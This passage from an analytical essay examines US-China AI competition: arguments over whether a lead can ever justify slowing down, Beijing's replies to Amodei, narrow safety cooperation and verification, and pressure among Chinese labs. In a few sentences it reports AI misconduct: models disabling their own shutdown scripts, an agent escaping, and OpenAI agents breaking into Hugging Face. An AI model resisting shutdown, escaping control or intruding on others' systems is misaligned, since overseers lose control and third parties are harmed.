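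Qian raises a different objection, that no lead will ever feel large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her the US should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far, and no one had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, but people still say China is catching up and point to its engineers, electricity or data.

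She doubts that these would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Electricity cannot make up for missing chips, and only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese. If she is right, the US can never meet the condition of getting ahead first, and that condition becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

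Her objection stands until supporters of Amodei's rule say how long a lead is enough to begin. If they said twelve months, for example, outsiders could measure whether the US had reached it.

### The Chinese official reply

Chinese officials and state media reject the calls to slow down, mainly because of who is making them. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper in English as accusing Amodei of wanting to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* reports a milder response from foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could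 make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI.

The language is overheated, but it contains a serious argument. Amodei wants the US to slow down while widening its lead, which is possible only if China slows down more. His company, Anthropic, would sell more if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The company itself also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power.

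The two-player example gives both countries 4 for joint restraint. If restraint preserves the US lead, China may value it much less, at 2.5 for instance. Restraint is then worth 1 + 1.5*p* to China, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the US keeping its word, and racing is still worth 2 + *p*. Racing is therefore the better choice for China even if it is certain that the US will keep its word. To change this, the US would have to make a deal more valuable to China, for example by offering it a share in writing the rules.

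Chinese officials have publicly warned about AI themselves, which makes it hard for Beijing to dismiss every foreign warning as a plot. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI risks in a magazine run by the internet regulator. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that he listed six main risks. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes the article as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet. Chen's main concern was that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes and bots to wage "cognitive warfare". He also wrote about AI hacking and foreign spies who use AI to gather state and trade secrets.

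A Chinese official could reply that these dangers come mostly from what other people do with AI, and that more control at home and better defences would deal with them without Chinese developers having to slow down. Chen also warned that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to restrict technology and "monopolise" standards, which is close to what Global Times said about Amodei. Chen's article did not mention the calls to slow down.

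That reply is consistent but covers only part of the problem. TC260's latest framework lists models that disable their own shutdown scripts, and a stronger firewall against foreigners won't stop a Chinese model from doing this. Chen's fear of AI hacking also gives China a practical reason to want early warning when a US agent escapes.

### Agreeing on small things

Supporters of narrow cooperation would set aside the overall race and look for subjects where cheating gains a country little. A country gains almost nothing if its commercial chatbots help strangers make a pathogen, so the prize for "racing alone" on that subject is close to zero, even for governments that consider the prize for superintelligence enormous. Two countries can therefore be in the second version of the example on one subject and the first version on another.

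People who disagree about much else support this position. McGuire wants any dialogue to be limited to safety. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would pair the biological weapons ban he proposed at the UN with required testing of powerful models before release, and only later seek a "speed limit" on self-improving AI. IFP recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Brian Tse's Concordia AI has pursued similar aims through its workshop on early warning.

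Qian's argument also supports the case for cooperation. If no lead will ever feel large enough, countries that wait for a comfortable one will never start cooperating, so they might as well begin with whatever is possible now.

The subjects on which rivals can most easily cooperate may not be the most dangerous ones. The New Indian Express illustrates this with two examples from arms control. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they could not. The SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would therefore cover an area where cheating may bring the largest gains and be the hardest to detect.

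Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the US firm Gladstone AI, are pessimistic about a treaty after interviewing leading arms control negotiators. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the US Senate would have to ratify a treaty, which he thinks it won't do, and that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown does not exist. The brothers expect that only a disaster that killed many people would bring Trump and Xi to an emergency agreement.

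Even so, the possibility of a disaster is a reason to start small work early. If the two presidents suddenly wanted to stop the most dangerous projects, they would need inspectors, tested tools and officials who knew each other, and nobody could produce these in a week. McGuire's own historical account fits this. US and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nine months after it the two countries had a hotline and a test ban. The crisis made them willing to agree, and their earlier negotiations probably helped them do so quickly.

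Narrow cooperation cannot replace a decision about the race itself. Two countries could exchange incident reports for years while both built systems that neither could control. But if narrow cooperation fails, little is lost, unlike with a long unilateral pause or a campaign to get two years ahead.

### The companies that the example leaves out

At least eight companies in China build large AI models, and they compete with one another as well as with the US. A two-player model of the rivalry omits this domestic competition because it treats each country as a single actor that makes and carries out decisions. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described the competitive pressure in a widely shared September blog post. He expects that within a year AI will match his skill at writing kernels, the low-level code that makes models run fast. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes his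 reason for carrying on, which is that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

More players also make promises less reliable. Suppose eight companies in one country each have a 90% chance of keeping to an agreed limit, independently of the others. The chance that all eight keep to it is about 43%, below the one half that restraint needs in the example. This calculation overstates the risk in some ways, because a company far behind could break the limit without doing much damage, and a government can press all eight at once. But a foreign government that trusted each company could still have good reason to doubt that all of them would keep to the limit.

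Beijing can put much more pressure on its companies than Washington can, but neither has full control. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours. A day later, the US president called fear of AI a "hoax". A Chinese official trying to estimate *p* for the US would have to decide whether to believe the company heads or the president. The official would also have to allow for accidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though the company had not decided to attack anyone.

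Engineers' opinions of each other also matter, because engineers would have to carry out any agreement. Liu wrote that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and the comments on his post were overwhelmingly supportive. ChinaTalk's writer fears that the Chinese people who know the US AI community best are coming to see it as driven only by hostility to China. People who believe that will put *p* close to zero whatever their governments sign, as will US engineers who think the same of Chinese laboratories.
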